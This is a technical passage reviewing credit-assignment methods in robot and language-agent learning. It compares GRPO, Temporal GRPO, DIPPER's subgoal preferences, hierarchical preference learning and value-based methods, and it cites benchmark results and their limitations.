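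On a real arm with a dexterous hand, OVOGO raised success at stacking blocks from 45% to 80%. RECAP and another value-based method, LWD, each reached 65%. Each method had 20 trials, so OVOGO's lead was three successes. In simulation, its lead over LWD was 1 point on RoboTwin 2.0 and 3 to 5 points on two other benchmarks.

### Comparing attempts stage by stage

Training a value function is difficult when the only reward comes at the end. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, avoids it by running several attempts at the same task and comparing their results. The advantage of attempt i is

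Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average R) / standard deviation of R

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The update multiplies the push on every action in the attempt by this one number. GRPO has no preference loss, but it spreads credit as evenly as a preference loss on whole attempts does. A failed attempt with a good grip lowers the probability of that grip.

*Temporal GRPO* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares attempts one stage at a time. A vision-language model proposes stages from the instruction and the first camera image, and a second program turns them into an ordered list of conditions that a detector can check. The method compares attempts on a stage only if they completed the previous one. It applies the result only to the actions between the completion of the previous stage and the completion of the current one.

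Suppose a robot makes eight attempts at the peg task. Two fail to grip the peg, four carry it to the hole but can't insert it, and two succeed.

| Attempts | GRPO, all actions | Grip | Carry | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two that insert the peg | +1.73 | +0.58 | 0 | +1.41 |
| Four that fail at the hole | −0.58 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Two that fail to grip | −0.58 | −1.73 | not reached | not reached |

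GRPO discourages the grips in the four attempts that failed at the hole. Temporal GRPO encourages those grips, and it gives the carry no credit because every attempt that reached the carry completed it.

To test this directly, Zhou and colleagues picked groups of attempts at long LIBERO tasks that had completed the same early stages and then diverged. They measured how one policy update changed the chance of completing each stage. Ordinary GRPO made the robot worse at the shared early stages. Temporal GRPO left those stages almost unchanged and improved the stage where the attempts diverged the most. After full training on these tasks, the success rate was 99.1% with Temporal GRPO and 88.4% with ordinary GRPO.

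On RoboTwin 2.0, Temporal GRPO averaged 75.8% and ordinary GRPO 46.4%. A third version combined the same detected stages into one reward per attempt and reached 59.2%. About 13 points of the gain therefore came from knowing which stages each attempt had completed, and about 17 from applying the credit to the right stage. But SimpleVLA-RL, which also scores whole attempts by their final outcome, reached 68.8% with its own recommended settings, so settings can evidently matter more than credit assignment. Temporal GRPO led SimpleVLA-RL, the best alternative, by 7 points overall, 8.3 on short tasks and 6.2 on the longest ones. If better temporal credit were the only cause, one would expect a larger lead on the longest tasks.

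During training, the detector uses information from the simulator that the policy doesn't receive. Testing doesn't require this information, but training on a real robot would need a detector that works from cameras and other sensors. The method was not tested on a real robot. It also assumes that stages come in a fixed order, so it handles retries and alternative routes poorly.

An off-centre grip still completes the first stage if the condition is only that the gripper holds the peg. The grip then gets positive credit, and the movements at the hole get the blame when the peg jams. The attempts in the insertion group look comparable because they completed the same stages, but some of them start insertion with a crooked peg. A stricter condition would solve this if someone knows in advance which grips will fail.

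Finer comparisons don't always help. In the earlier *TGRPO*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) combined an advantage for the whole attempt with one for each time step, and found that the whole-attempt advantage generally had more influence on performance. The step advantage compares rewards at the same time step in every attempt. But the robot may still be reaching for an object in a slow attempt when it is already lifting it in a fast one, so the two steps have little in common. Comparing attempts at the same stage avoids this mismatch.

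### Preferences over subgoals

DPO can also be easier to apply when each preference covers fewer decisions. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents DIPPER, in which an upper policy picks a subgoal every 7 or 15 steps, such as a position for the gripper or a block. A lower policy learns to reach each subgoal through ordinary reinforcement learning with SAC, with a reward for reaching it. The preference loss applies only to the upper policy. At one subgoal every 15 steps, a 225-step attempt becomes a sequence of 15 subgoals, so one preference covers 15 choices.

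The upper policy might pick subgoals that the lower one can't reach. DIPPER therefore uses a value function in the DPO loss. For each subgoal, let the shortfall be the difference between the value the lower policy could achieve with further training and the value it achieves now. The score of an attempt is

S = sum over subgoals of [β log π(subgoal | state) + λ · shortfall]

and the loss is the usual one on the difference between two scores. If an attempt wins despite a hard subgoal, the shortfall already accounts for part of its lead, so training raises the probability of that subgoal less.

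The derivation follows the one for text, so the formula doesn't account for chance. Singh and colleagues list chance as one reason DPO doesn't transfer directly to robots. For the upper policy, chance includes whether the lower policy reaches its subgoal. An attempt may lose a comparison because the lower policy performed poorly when the robot recorded the attempt, and the label will still count against a sensible subgoal after the lower policy has improved.

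In simulation, DIPPER had the highest success rates at picking up a block, pushing a block and a kitchen task, but three other hierarchical methods did better in a maze. DIPPER also clearly beat DPO applied to single actions, but this comparison doesn't isolate credit assignment, because choosing subgoals also makes exploration easier. Removing the value term lowered success, so DIPPER, too, depends on value estimation. A program generated the preference labels by counting how often an attempt was at the final goal when a subgoal period ended. Each task used about 10,000 comparisons, which would have been a lot for people to judge.

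Subgoals also have to capture the details that determine success. In the block tasks, a subgoal is a position for the block. If a peg task used the same kind of subgoal, the lower policy could carry the peg to the right place with either a central or an off-centre grip and earn the same reward. If the off-centre grip then made the peg jam, the preference loss would penalize the choice of positions.

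### The same choice in language agents

Language agents face this choice of scale too, although their actions are text. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, compared DPO on whole trajectories with DPO from individual steps in household tasks, online shopping and database queries. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.5 with the first method and 63.8 with the second. Comparing whole trajectories gives a stable signal but doesn't locate the mistake. The step-level version estimates each step's reward from a few noisy continuations.

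Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL) adds a third loss for groups of actions, such as walking to a fridge, opening it and taking an apple. GPT-4o divides an expert's trajectory into these groups. For each group, the original model generates an alternative of the same length from the same point, so the two can be compared from the same state. This is easier in a text environment than on a real robot, where objects have to be physically put back before the alternative can be tried.

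HPL averaged 67.3, and removing the group loss lowered the score more than removing either of the other two losses. Part of the gain came from ordering the training data from short, easy groups to long, difficult ones. In a separate experiment, HPL scored 67.8 with this ordering and 65.3 without it. Sensible group boundaries mattered less, since cutting trajectories into blocks of three actions still gave 66.3.

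Gao and colleagues also prove that groups of a suitable length reduce the variance of the loss while adding little bias. But their formula for that length gives little practical guidance. With a discount of 0.99, a β of 0.1, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed bias of 0.1, the suitable length is about 530 actions, which is longer than a whole peg attempt. The experiments are better evidence for groups than the theorem is, and they also show that the trade-off between whole attempts and single steps doesn't depend on continuous actions or on likelihoods that take a lot of compute.

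### Whether value errors outweigh the benefit

A common reason to use DPO or CPL is to avoid training a value function, whose errors can spread through bootstrapping and degrade the policy. Bringing value estimates back seems to give up that advantage.

However, a preference loss on segments doesn't remove the need for value estimates. CPL relies on the judge to foresee an action's consequences, and DPO leaves out the values at the two ends of a segment. The choice is therefore between errors in a learned value and errors in the judge's forecast or in the loss.

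The robot methods also limit the damage a wrong value can do. RECAP trains its value function without bootstrapping between successive value estimates, and an error changes the policy's training only if it moves an action across the threshold. Without bootstrapping, the estimator is less efficient, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge, because it measures how well the policies in the data did, not how well a better one could do. HABC keeps its weights between 0 and 2 before rescaling them. OVOGO is more vulnerable to wrong values because its policy trains on the critic's scores for actions that no robot has tried. Even so, using the critic to pick the best of eight chunks from the final policy raised success on RoboTwin 2.0 from 68.2% to 70.4%, which would be unlikely if the policy had mainly learned to exploit the critic's errors.

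The objection still partly holds. OVOGO's critic was almost useless when it learned from returns alone, so a value function can predict how an attempt will go even if it can't choose between two similar actions. RECAP's throughput on box assembly fell after the first round of training and doubled only after the second. These methods also need many attempts per task, from 100 for OVOGO to more than a thousand for RECAP in some cases.

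Few studies compare value estimates directly with preference losses. In FlowPRO's tests, a variant of π*0.6 did about as well as the trajectory-level preference loss but worse than FlowPRO. Value estimates therefore seem a good substitute when nobody can supply reliable same-state pairs, but they are not clearly better when an operator can.

Value estimates also need a target to predict. Success is easy to label for a folded shirt or an inserted peg, but not for carrying an object in a way that looks careful. For goals like that, a reward model fitted to judged segments would have to supply the rewards, and its errors would carry over into the value estimates.
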